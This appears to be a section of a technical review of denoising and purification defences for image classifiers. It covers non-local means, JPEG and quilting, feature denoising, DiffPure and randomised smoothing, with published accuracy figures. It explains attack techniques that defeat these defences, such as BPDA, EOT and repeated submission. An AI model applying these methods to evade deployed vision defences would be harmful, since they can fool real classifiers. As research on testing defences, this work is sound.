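The distance of 0 here comes from comparing the pixel's own patch with itself. In a noisy image that patch would dominate the average, so Buades and colleagues reduce its weight to the largest weight among the other patches. They also subtract $2\sigma^2$ from each squared distance, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, because noise alone makes two copies of the same patch differ by about that much.

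### Window, patch and strength

Xu and colleagues write the settings as three numbers. "Non-local means (13-3-4)" means a 13×13 search window, 3×3 patches and a strength of 4. A larger window gives more patches to average but takes longer. Larger patches make the comparison more reliable in very noisy images.

They used the version in OpenCV, a free image-processing library. According to OpenCV's *Denoising* page, the function converts the image to the CIELAB colour space, then denoises lightness and colour separately. Each has its own strength setting, so the three-number notation leaves one setting out. The defaults are a 21×21 window, 7×7 patches and a strength of 3 for both, although an OpenCV tutorial suggests a strength of about 10.

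The strength $h$ controls how different two patches can be and still count as similar. The distances in the example above fit an $h$ of 10 if the second patch is uniformly 10 steps brighter than the first and the third is uniformly 20 steps brighter. Halving $h$ to 5 leaves the pixel at about 100, and doubling it to 20 moves it to 107. The stronger filter removes more noise if the brightness differences are noise, but it blurs real detail if they are the faint edge of a cloud.

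Duval, Aujol and Gousseau analyse this trade-off and conclude that the best settings vary across an image. The size of an adversarial perturbation varies too. *Feature squeezing* uses a fixed filter strength, whereas *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) trains small networks to choose the strength of BM3D, a related patch-matching filter.

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off by testing each version of the filter as a detector on its own. They set each detection threshold using only clean images, so the threshold also shows how much the filter changes the model's predictions on ordinary photographs.

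| Filter | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-10: attacks detected | ImageNet: threshold | ImageNet: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-3-2 | 0.28 | 48.4% | 0.71 | 61.8% |
| 11-3-4 | 0.75 | 55.1% | 1.04 | 74.7% |
| 13-3-2 | 0.29 | 49.0% | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| 13-3-4 | 0.83 | 54.7% | 1.05 | 75.1% |

The window size made almost no difference. Doubling the strength raised detection by about 13 points on ImageNet. Much of that gain was against BIM, where detection rose from 16% to 47% with the smaller window. On CIFAR-10, doubling the strength raised detection by only 6 or 7 points and nearly tripled the disturbance to clean images.

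### Results against the eleven attacks

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the model gave the correct label after non-local means (11-3-4), using the same static tests as for their other filters. They skipped MNIST because handwritten digits contain few similar patches to average.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no filter | CIFAR-10: filtered | ImageNet: no filter | ImageNet: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
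| FGSM | 15% | 27% | 1% | 10% |
| BIM | 8% | 46% | 0% | 25% |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity, next class | 0% | 80% | 0% | 77% |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity, least likely | 0% | 84% | 0% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 76% | 11% | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, next class | 0% | 84% | 10% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, least likely | 0% | 88% | 3% | 86% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, next class | 0% | 11% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, least likely | 0% | 11% | 0% | 47% |
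| JSMA, next class | 0% | 44% | – | – |
| JSMA, least likely | 0% | 32% | – | – |
| **All attacks** | 2.27% | 53.00% | 2.78% | 57.11% |
| **Clean images** | 94.84% | 91.18% | 69.70% | 65.40% |

These counts imply that retention is between 46% and 48% on CIFAR-10 and between 41% and 44% on ImageNet, including any errors the filter alone caused.

The 2×2 median filter did better overall, mainly because of the L0 attacks. Without those attacks the averages are closer, at 69% for non-local means and 74% for the median filter on CIFAR-10, and 61% and 63% on ImageNet. Non-local means did less damage to clean CIFAR-10 images, but on ImageNet the two filters had the same clean accuracy.

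The weight formula explains the poor result against L0 attacks. In the CIFAR-10 images from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack aimed at the next class, the most altered value in each image changed by about 166 out of 255 on average. In a grey 3×3 patch, one pixel changed by that much adds about 3,000 to the squared distance from an otherwise identical patch. At a filter strength of 4, $h^2$ is only 16, so the other patch gets a weight of almost zero. The filter then has nothing to average the altered pixel with and leaves it almost unchanged.

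The same attack survived less often on ImageNet, even though it changed individual pixels more. Those images may have been fragile, since reducing them to 4-bit colour restored the correct label on 38% and 67% of them, even though it can't remove changes that large either.

### When averaging should fail

Averaging cancels noise only if the errors differ from patch to patch and balance out around zero. Camera noise roughly meets that condition, but an attacker chooses the perturbation and has no reason to meet it. If a pixel's value is off by 4 steps in each of nine matching patches, averaging typically leaves an error of 1.3 steps when the directions are random, but 4 steps when all nine errors are upward.

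A smooth change, such as a gradual brightening across the sky, should survive because neighbouring patches all shift together. A pattern that repeats on every brick of a wall should also survive. An attack could produce such a pattern without being designed to beat the filter, since a convolutional network applies the same operations everywhere in the image and an attack on it may well alter similar patches in similar ways. Changes to the content itself should survive most easily. If someone repaints a car blue, every patch of the bodywork is blue, so averaging those patches keeps the new colour.

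Even a filter that removes most of a perturbation may not remove enough. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images. They deleted a random share of each image's exact perturbation and left the photograph intact, which a real defender could not do. With FGSM perturbations of 8/255, deleting half the perturbation barely helped. Deleting 80% raised accuracy from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

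These figures don't carry over directly to non-local means, because random deletion leaves the remaining changes at full size, while averaging tends to shrink all of them. A second experiment, by Niu and colleagues, is closer to what a smoothing filter does. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like BIM, and split the perturbations into a smooth component and three components of fine detail. The smooth component could do considerable damage on its own.

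Recent attacks would be a good test of these predictions, but the filter seems to have dropped out of the usual set:

| Attack paper | Filters and related defences |
|---|---|
| *GapAttack* (2026) | JPEG, Gaussian blur, colour jitter, three geometric changes |
| *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) | JPEG, Gaussian smoothing, cropping |
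| *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) | JPEG, 6-bit colour |
| Ran and Zhao | JPEG, Gaussian blur |
| *AdvAD* (2025) | JPEG, reduced colour depth, random smoothing |
| *Latent Danger Zone* | JPEG, reduced colour depth, pixel deflection, two learned or generative purifiers |

None of the six uses non-local means, so they provide no results or settings to compare with 11-3-4. The static evidence for this filter therefore rests largely on attacks from 2017 and earlier.

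### Adding noise before the filter

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) asked whether randomness would make feature squeezing harder to beat. Their defence adds a random amount between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$ to every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and then applies the filter. An attacker who knows about the defence still can't predict the exact image the model will receive.

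In these tests, "white-box" describes only an attacker who knows both the defence and the model, and is therefore adaptive. A grey-box attacker knows only the model. The grey-box tests reused the models and images from *Feature Squeezing*, with results averaged over 200 random draws.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy on adversarial images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local means | CIFAR-10 | 53.00% | 91.18% |
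| Noise ($\delta$ = 0.05), then non-local means | CIFAR-10 | 60.58% | 90.90% |
| Non-local means | ImageNet | 57.11% | 65.40% |
| Noise ($\delta$ = 0.1), then non-local means | ImageNet | 68.71% | 64.50% |
| Noise ($\delta$ = 0.1) alone | ImageNet | 67.82% | 64.00% |

On ImageNet, random noise raised accuracy against the attacks that had best survived the filter, from 10% to 33% on FGSM images and from 25% to 55% on BIM images. It lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the Carlini–Wagner L2 images, which the filter had already handled well.

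The last row suggests that the filter contributed little to the improvement. Noise alone beat non-local means alone by more than 10 points, and adding the filter to the noise gained less than one more point. Sharad and colleagues tested only 200 clean ImageNet photographs, so the difference in clean accuracy between the last two rows is a single image.

At a strength of $h = 4$, non-local means denoising probably removes very little of the added noise, although smoothing filters are said to average it out. Noise with a $\delta$ of 0.1 moves colour values by up to 25 steps, so two noisy copies of the same patch have a squared distance of roughly 430. Because $h^2$ is only 16, each copy gets almost no weight in the other's average.

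Sharad and colleagues used colour reduction as the filter in their white-box tests, not non-local means. The attacker averaged over many random draws and used an approximate gradient for the rounding step. Without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 iterations to bring the model's average confidence in the target label to 80%. With randomness ($\delta = 0.2$), it needed about 140 iterations to reach 60% and had to change the image more. None of the defences they tested stopped a white-box attacker.

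There is no obvious reason to expect non-local means to resist adaptive attackers better than other transformations do. Its weights vary smoothly with the pixel values, so an attacker can usually compute a gradient through it. The CIFAR-10 feature-squeezing detector included this filter, and the high-confidence attack still beat the detector 94% of the time. Other transformations have also done badly against adaptive attackers. In *DRIFT* (2025), robust accuracy fell below 10% on two of the models tested, for both JPEG compression and BaRT, a defence built from random transformations.

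### Filtered images as training data

In *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising*, Aneja, Aneja and colleagues (2022) added filtered copies of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images to the training data. They used filter strengths of 3, 5 and 15, with 7×7 patches and a 21×21 window. They did not filter the attacked test images, so the study doesn't show whether filtering removes a perturbation.

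Training with the extra images helped somewhat. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the strongest attack cut MNIST accuracy by 60.6 points with ordinary training and by 51.3 points with the extra images. On CIFAR-10, the losses were about 73 and 60 points. For a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, Aneja and colleagues report losses of 66 and 56 points but describe the improvement as 4 points, although the difference between those figures is 10.

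They call the filtered copies "adversarial examples", although nobody optimised them to fool a model. They compare their method only with training on the original images, so some other way of adding varied images might have worked just as well. The largest perturbation was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, about 76 steps out of 255, which would be obvious in a colour photograph.

### Filtering inside the network

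Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, applied the filter inside the model instead of to the image. A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where the network has detected various patterns. A perturbation that is faint in the pixels can grow from layer to layer until the maps show strong activity where the image has nothing relevant.

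Their denoising block replaces the features $x_i$ at each location with a weighted average over all locations:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j$$

The weight $f$ is larger when the features at the two locations are more similar, and $C(x)$ normalises the result. In the best version, the network learns how to compare features. The block then passes the average through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the feature channels, and adds the result to the original features. This lets the network learn how much of the denoised signal to use without losing the original.

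The researchers added four of these blocks to ResNet-152, a large image classifier, and trained the whole network only on adversarial images. A PGD attack generated new images for each training step, changing pixel values by up to 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. The baseline model took about 52 hours to train on 128 graphics processors, whereas a pixel filter needs no training.

The main test was adaptive, since the attacker could calculate gradients through the denoising blocks. With 10 PGD iterations, the adversarially trained network scored 52.5% without the blocks and 55.7% with them. With 2,000 iterations, the scores were 39.2% and 42.6%. The best earlier result against 10 iterations was 27.9%, on a different network, so most of the advance probably came from adversarial training and the larger model. The attacks targeted randomly chosen classes, which makes them easier to resist than untargeted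 attacks.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the blocks helped only by making the network bigger, using a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution but left out the denoising. All the denoising blocks beat it, including those with mean and median filters, and some had exactly as many parameters as the null block. Denoising alone wasn't enough. Removing the 1×1 convolution cut accuracy under a 100-iteration attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the link back to the original features the network failed to train.

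The blocks made no clear difference to clean accuracy when the researchers trained only on clean images. The network with blocks scored 79.08% on clean images after ordinary training, but 65.30% after adversarial training.

They then tested the network against the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, whose creators had no access to it. Here they used an all-or-nothing score, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. With $K$ attacks and $x_i^{(k)}$ as the version of image $i$ made by attack $k$:

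$$\text{all-or-nothing accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i \text{ for every } k = 1,\ldots,K\}}{N}$$

The all-or-nothing score can be far lower than average accuracy. If five attacks each fool the model on a different fifth of the images, average accuracy is 80% but the all-or-nothing score is zero. The 2017 competition's winning defence had an all-or-nothing score of 0.04%.

| Model (pixel changes up to 32 out of 255) | All-or-nothing accuracy |
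|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four non-local means blocks | 46.4% |
| With non-local means after every residual block | 49.5% |

Blocks with local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null blocks, so averaging across the whole feature map seems to matter here. A network with non-local blocks throughout won the 2018 competition, scoring 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up.

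The same rule makes the pixel filter look much weaker. Xu and colleagues used the same 100 starting photographs for every attack on a dataset, so the all-or-nothing score can't be higher than the filter's score against the most successful attack. For non-local means (11-3-4), the all-or-nothing score is therefore at most 11% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, compared with averages of 53% and 57%.

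## Restoring the image: input transformations and diffusion purification

Median filters and non-local means adjust the pixels that the attacker supplied. Other defences discard much of the image and rebuild it, relying on what ordinary photographs look like. Guo and colleagues reported strong results from two such filters in 2017. In 2022, DiffPure rebuilt the image with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Other researchers later used better attacks to reduce accuracy to 0% for the 2017 filters and about 46% for DiffPure.

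### Three filters from 2017

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, ranging from flat brightness to something like a fine chessboard. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, more coarsely for the finer patterns, which people barely notice. At quality 75, the setting in these tests, the usual software rounds the amount of the flat pattern to a multiple of 8 and that of the finest pattern to a multiple of 50.

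If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every brightness value in a block by 4, the amount of each pattern typically changes by about 4. A smooth patch of sky contains almost none of the finest pattern, and JPEG rounds any amount below 25 to zero, so that part of the perturbation disappears. But an attacker who arranges the same changes of 4 to match the finest pattern can raise its amount to about 26, which JPEG rounds up to 50, making the pattern nearly twice as strong.

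For total variation minimisation, Guo and colleagues keep a random half of the colour values in the image and ignore the rest. They then look for the simplest image $z$ that roughly agrees with the values they kept from the input $x$:

$$\min_z \; \lVert M \odot (z-x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for every value the researchers keep and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(z)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 100, 100, 104, 100 has a total variation of 8, and changing the third pixel to 100 reduces it to zero. A larger $\lambda$ (they used 0.03) gives a smoother image that matches the input less closely.

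Image quilting builds the new image entirely from patches of other photographs. The researchers collected a million random 5×5 patches from the ImageNet training photos. For each position on a grid, the filter finds the patches that most resemble the input there and pastes one in, cutting the overlaps to minimise visible joins. In some experiments, it picked at random from the ten closest patches. The new image contains none of the attacker's pixels, although they still influence which patches the filter chooses.

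The researchers expected total variation and quilting to be hard to attack because both are random and difficult to differentiate. They considered the median filter weak because an attacker can compute a gradient through it, and suspected that JPEG and non-local means were weaker too because neither is random.

### Grey-box and black-box results

To measure the strength of an attack, Guo and colleagues divided the length of each change by the length of the image and averaged over the $N$ test images:

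$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_n-x'_n\rVert_2}{\lVert x_n\rVert_2}$$

They called this the normalised L2 dissimilarity. For an image with a typical pixel value of 128, a score of 0.06 means that pixels typically change by nearly 8 steps out of 255. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, all untargeted. The classifier was ResNet-50, which labels 76% of clean ImageNet photos correctly.

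In the first grey-box test, the attacker knew the network but not the filter. With total variation or quilting, the network labelled 30–40% of the adversarial images correctly. A simpler defence, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops, reached 40–60%. Accuracy with quilting hardly changed as the attacks got stronger, but quilting badly reduced accuracy on clean photos, so many of the errors probably came from the filter.

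The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on filtered photographs, which made every filter much more effective. They called this test black-box because they reused the adversarial images made for the original network. Quilting now stopped 80–90% of the attacks, even at strengths near 0.08. The best combination of filters, used with the larger network Inception-v4, scored 75% on clean photos and 70–72% on adversarial ones.

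Finally, they let the attacker make new images for the retrained networks, still without knowing about the filter. These are the results at a strength of 0.06:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
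| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

Ensemble adversarial training, a competing defence, trains a network on adversarial images made for several other networks. It used FGSM images in training, which explains why it did well against FGSM but badly against the other attacks.

The paper's best-known claim is that the best defence stops 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones. The 60% seems to leave out images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, so it isn't a robust accuracy. The network labels 76% of clean photos correctly, so stopping 60% of attacks on those would mean labelling about 46% of all the adversarial images correctly, which fits the grey-box results.

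### Finding a gradient through the filter

In all of these tests, the attacker ignored the filter. An attacker who accounts for it needs a gradient through both the filter and the model. Rounding leaves no usable gradient, as with colour reduction in the feature-squeezing tests. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. A random filter causes a different problem because the gradient changes with each run.

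For shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which swaps the filter for a smooth stand-in, but only when computing the gradient. Filters are supposed to return nearly the same picture, so the simplest stand-in is one that does nothing. If $g$ is the filter, $f$ the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

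The attacker runs the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient on the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. For example, reducing colour to 4 bits changes a pixel value of 120 to 119. If the gradient at 119 points towards brighter values, the attacker raises the original pixel a little at a time. The filtered value stays at 119 until the original reaches 128, when it jumps to 136 and the attacker gets a new gradient. This takes more steps than using an exact gradient would. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real filter with an approximation for computing the filtered image as well as the gradient, the attack either failed completely or worked far less well.

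For random filters, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ random versions of the filter:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of random transformations and $t_i$ is one draw from it. Later papers call $n$ the number of EOT samples.

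Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against JPEG and colour reduction, EOT against cropping, and both against total variation and quilting. Their attacks on two other defences show the effect of each technique separately.

| Defence | Technique | Limit on the change | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the 2017 filters (ImageNet) | BPDA, EOT or both | Normalised L2 of 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% |
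| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | EOT | L-infinity of 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | BPDA | L-infinity of 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

The 2017 filters failed against changes one-sixth as large as those in the grey-box table, or little more than 1 step out of 255 for a typical pixel. The attack was also targeted, and it produced the attacker's chosen label every time. (The researchers did hear from the filters' creators that quilting might hold up better if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked.)

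The paper that introduced the resizing defence considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". An attack using EOT succeeded anyway, even though an image counted as a success only if the model misclassified it in all ten runs.

PixelDefend is closer to DiffPure. It uses a generative model to move a suspicious image to a more probable one nearby, on the theory that adversarial images are improbable. Results for a similar defence, Defense-GAN, cast doubt on this theory. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The actual defence was imperfect and altered many of these digits enough that they stopped being adversarial. A BPDA attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

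### Why each defence needs its own attack

BPDA and EOT soon became standard. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, they broke the thirteen defences they examined with existing techniques, by matching the attack better to each defence.

They found that the attacker has to choose which part of a defence to target, and that beating one or two components was enough to defeat several complicated defences. The attacker also needs a loss function that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success. An attack on a classifier with a detector, for example, might keep increasing the classifier's error while the detector still rejects every image, and further optimisation won't fix this. One remedy is to take an ordinary photo of a different class and make the adversarial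 image match that photo's activations inside the network, so that both the classifier and the detector are likely to treat it as normal.

Even with the right loss, gradients may not be the best way to search for adversarial images. Some of the thirteen defences were easier to beat with attacks that use only the model's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding a defence to an adversarially trained network often made it less robust, apparently because the training had relied on a weak attack.

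### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed using a diffusion model as the filter. Such a model learns to remove noise from photographs. To generate a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure instead starts with the suspicious image, partly covers it with noise and lets the model clean it up:

1. Take the image $x_a$ and add random noise $\epsilon$, giving $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
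2. Run the diffusion model backwards from this point until no noise remains, with a little fresh randomness at each step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The setting $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise) and determines $\alpha$. For the main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues used 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 steps out of 255, which is much larger than an attack limited to changes of 8 steps.

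Choosing the noise level involves a trade-off. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes clean and adversarial images easier to tell apart as groups. But noise also hides the picture, and with too much of it the model may turn a cat into a convincing dog. In their experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They set $t^*$ to 0.075 for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.15 for ImageNet, and up to 0.5 for large portraits.

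They also give an upper bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The bound is never smaller than the attacker's own change, so it doesn't guarantee that purification brings the image any closer to the original. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the distance on CIFAR-10 and found that purification more than tripled it, from an average L2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. DiffPure seems to draw a new picture that resembles the original, and the attacker's pattern gets lost along the way.

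### The original evaluation

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure adaptively, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with 20 EOT samples. The main obstacle was memory, because purifying one image can take 100 passes through a large network, and the usual way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every pass. They instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to compute the gradient without storing those results.

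DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier scored 70.64% on adversarial CIFAR-10 images with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and 89.02% on clean ones. The best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra training data scored 65.24% on adversarial images. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 and a ResNet-50, DiffPure scored 40.93% on adversarial images, against 37.89% for the best rival. The researchers calculated robust accuracy from only 512 images because each attack took so much computation.

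DiffPure had a bigger advantage against attacks that its rivals hadn't trained on. In a test of attacks that move pixels slightly instead of changing their values, it scored 55%, while a network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 5%. Nie and colleagues reported that purification was too slow for real-time use and couldn't remove changes to colour. The second weakness matters because later papers test DiffPure against colour changes and edits made with diffusion models.

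When the researchers removed the randomness from the second step, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could also have been making the attack less effective.

### Lower figures from 2023 onwards

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method was giving AutoAttack poor gradients. The method is exact in theory but relies on a numerical solver that makes small errors. They instead computed gradients from a shortened version of DiffPure, which removes the same amount of noise in 20 large steps rather than 100 small ones and so needs little enough memory for ordinary backpropagation. They then tested the resulting adversarial images against the full 100-step defence.

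Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, did without the shortened version. They saved memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed, and so obtained the gradient of the full defence. Both teams used PGD with 200 steps. All these figures are for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255:

| Source | Attack | Source of the gradient | EOT samples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
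| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 20 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Stand-in for the purifier | 20 | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint method | 20 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 20 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Shortened purifier | 20 | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD | Full purifier | 20 | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD | Full purifier | 40 | 45.64% |

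Better gradients account for most of the fall. With PGD and 20 samples, switching from the adjoint method to the shortened purifier lowered accuracy by 27 points. Using fewer steps in the shortened purifier weakened the attack, leaving DiffPure with 50% accuracy at 10 steps instead of 20, and 63% at 4 steps. Once the attacker had the full gradient, doubling either the number of samples or the number of PGD steps changed almost nothing. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which also used exact gradients and EOT, reports lower robustness than was originally claimed for DiffPure.

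BPDA, which had been so effective against the 2017 filters, was the weakest attack in the table. Its simplest form assumes that the filter returns nearly the same image, and DiffPure doesn't. The mistake is easy to miss, as Lee and Kim showed with GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that can steer the purified image towards the input. They tested it without steering and with two ways of measuring closeness to the input:

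| Steering | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering improves accuracy on clean images, but the version with the best clean accuracy has almost no robustness against PGD, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the attacker's changes. The BPDA column shows no loss of robustness from steering.

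DiffPure's other results held up better. Against L2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD with 20 samples was 79.45%, slightly higher than the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues reported with AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, its accuracy under PGD with 20 samples was 38.71%, only about 2 points below the original figure. The ImageNet test was lighter, though, using 20 PGD steps instead of 200.

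### How much of the robustness is randomness?

EOT finds an image that works against DiffPure on average, but DiffPure adds one specific draw of random noise to each image. Liu and Wei tested what happens when the attacker knows that noise in advance. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, PGD without EOT left 71.9% of images correctly labelled when the noise was unknown, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. With EOT and unknown noise, 59.3% were still correctly labelled. The changes EOT produced correlated only weakly (0.17) with the best changes for the actual noise. Liu and Wei also cite a figure of 16.8% from a separate fixed-noise test.

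Their EOT result is well above the 46% the other teams found, so their version of that attack was probably weaker. This doesn't affect the fixed-noise result, which involved no averaging.

It's debatable whether 23.7% is DiffPure's true robustness. A real service can draw new noise for every image, and Athalye and colleagues assumed that attackers know how a defence generates its randomness but not which values it will draw. By that standard, unpredictable noise is a legitimate part of the defence, and 46% is the fairer number. The 23.7% figure, measured with fixed noise, is still useful because it isolates what purification does to a perturbation. With the noise fixed, Liu and Wei found that DiffPure shrank the differences between slightly altered copies of an image to about a quarter, which helps but is often not enough to stop an attack.

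If a service draws new noise for each upload, every upload also gives the attacker another chance. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that most tests purify each adversarial image only once and therefore underestimate this risk. If an image fools the model in 20% of runs, a single test will probably count it as harmless, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. They also argue that averaging over all the random runs can give a gradient that works well for none of them, so their attack concentrates on the runs that look vulnerable.

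In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) make the same criticism of single tests. They also argue that an attack with accurate gradients acts mainly on the diffusion model, steering it into producing an image that the classifier will misclassify. They conclude that diffusion-based purification fails once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

Newer purifiers still have this problem. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, say that smooth, low-frequency changes are enough to defeat standard diffusion purification, citing the attack from *DiffBreak*. Their defence repeatedly adjusts the image to fit what the diffusion model predicts at several noise levels. They warn that an attack that can't follow the gradient through this whole loop will make the defence look much more robust than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) gave vanishing gradients, memory use and randomness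 as the reasons general-purpose attacks failed against diffusion purification, and all three also apply to this defence.

### Reading a failed static test

In the quilting experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker made the images. Guo and colleagues took Carlini–Wagner images made for the ordinary ResNet-50 and gave them to a network they had retrained on quilted photos, which labelled 64% correctly. When they made images of the same strength for the retrained network, it labelled 31% correctly. Athalye and colleagues then included the filters in the attack and reduced accuracy to 0% with much smaller changes to the images, although they used a different network.

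When a new attack fails after JPEG compression, the failure is therefore evidence about those particular images, which may sit only just inside the wrong class or use fine patterns that JPEG rounds away. A sensible paper would report the static result as a fact about the finished images and draw no conclusion about the strength of the filter.

An adaptive test can fail for similar reasons. Athalye and colleagues list some signs that the search has missed adversarial images that exist. An attack with no limit on its changes should succeed every time, since it could replace the cat with a dog. If the success rate stays below 100%, or stops rising as the limit increases, the search is probably stuck. It is also a bad sign if an attack works better without access to the model than with it.

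These checks take time, especially for DiffPure. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 30 passes through the diffusion model, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples would take almost ten days on a single A100 graphics processor. That is a good reason to run a static test, as long as it purifies each image several times and includes the clean originals. The originals are needed because DiffPure with a ResNet-50 labels only 68% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, so a test that counted every wrong label as a success would give an attack that does nothing a success rate of 32%.

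## Randomised smoothing of image classifiers

Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Unlike DiffPure, it doesn't remove the noise before classifying. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the returned label can't change as long as the L2 length of the attacker's change stays below a limit, which is larger when the label wins by a wider margin.

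Because this is a proof, a better attack can't overturn it the way Athalye and colleagues overturned the results for JPEG and quilting. But it covers only very small changes to the image, and it applies to wrong labels as well as right ones.

### The smoothed classifier

Start with any ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

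$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value and every image. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is about 128 steps out of 255, so the copies look very grainy.

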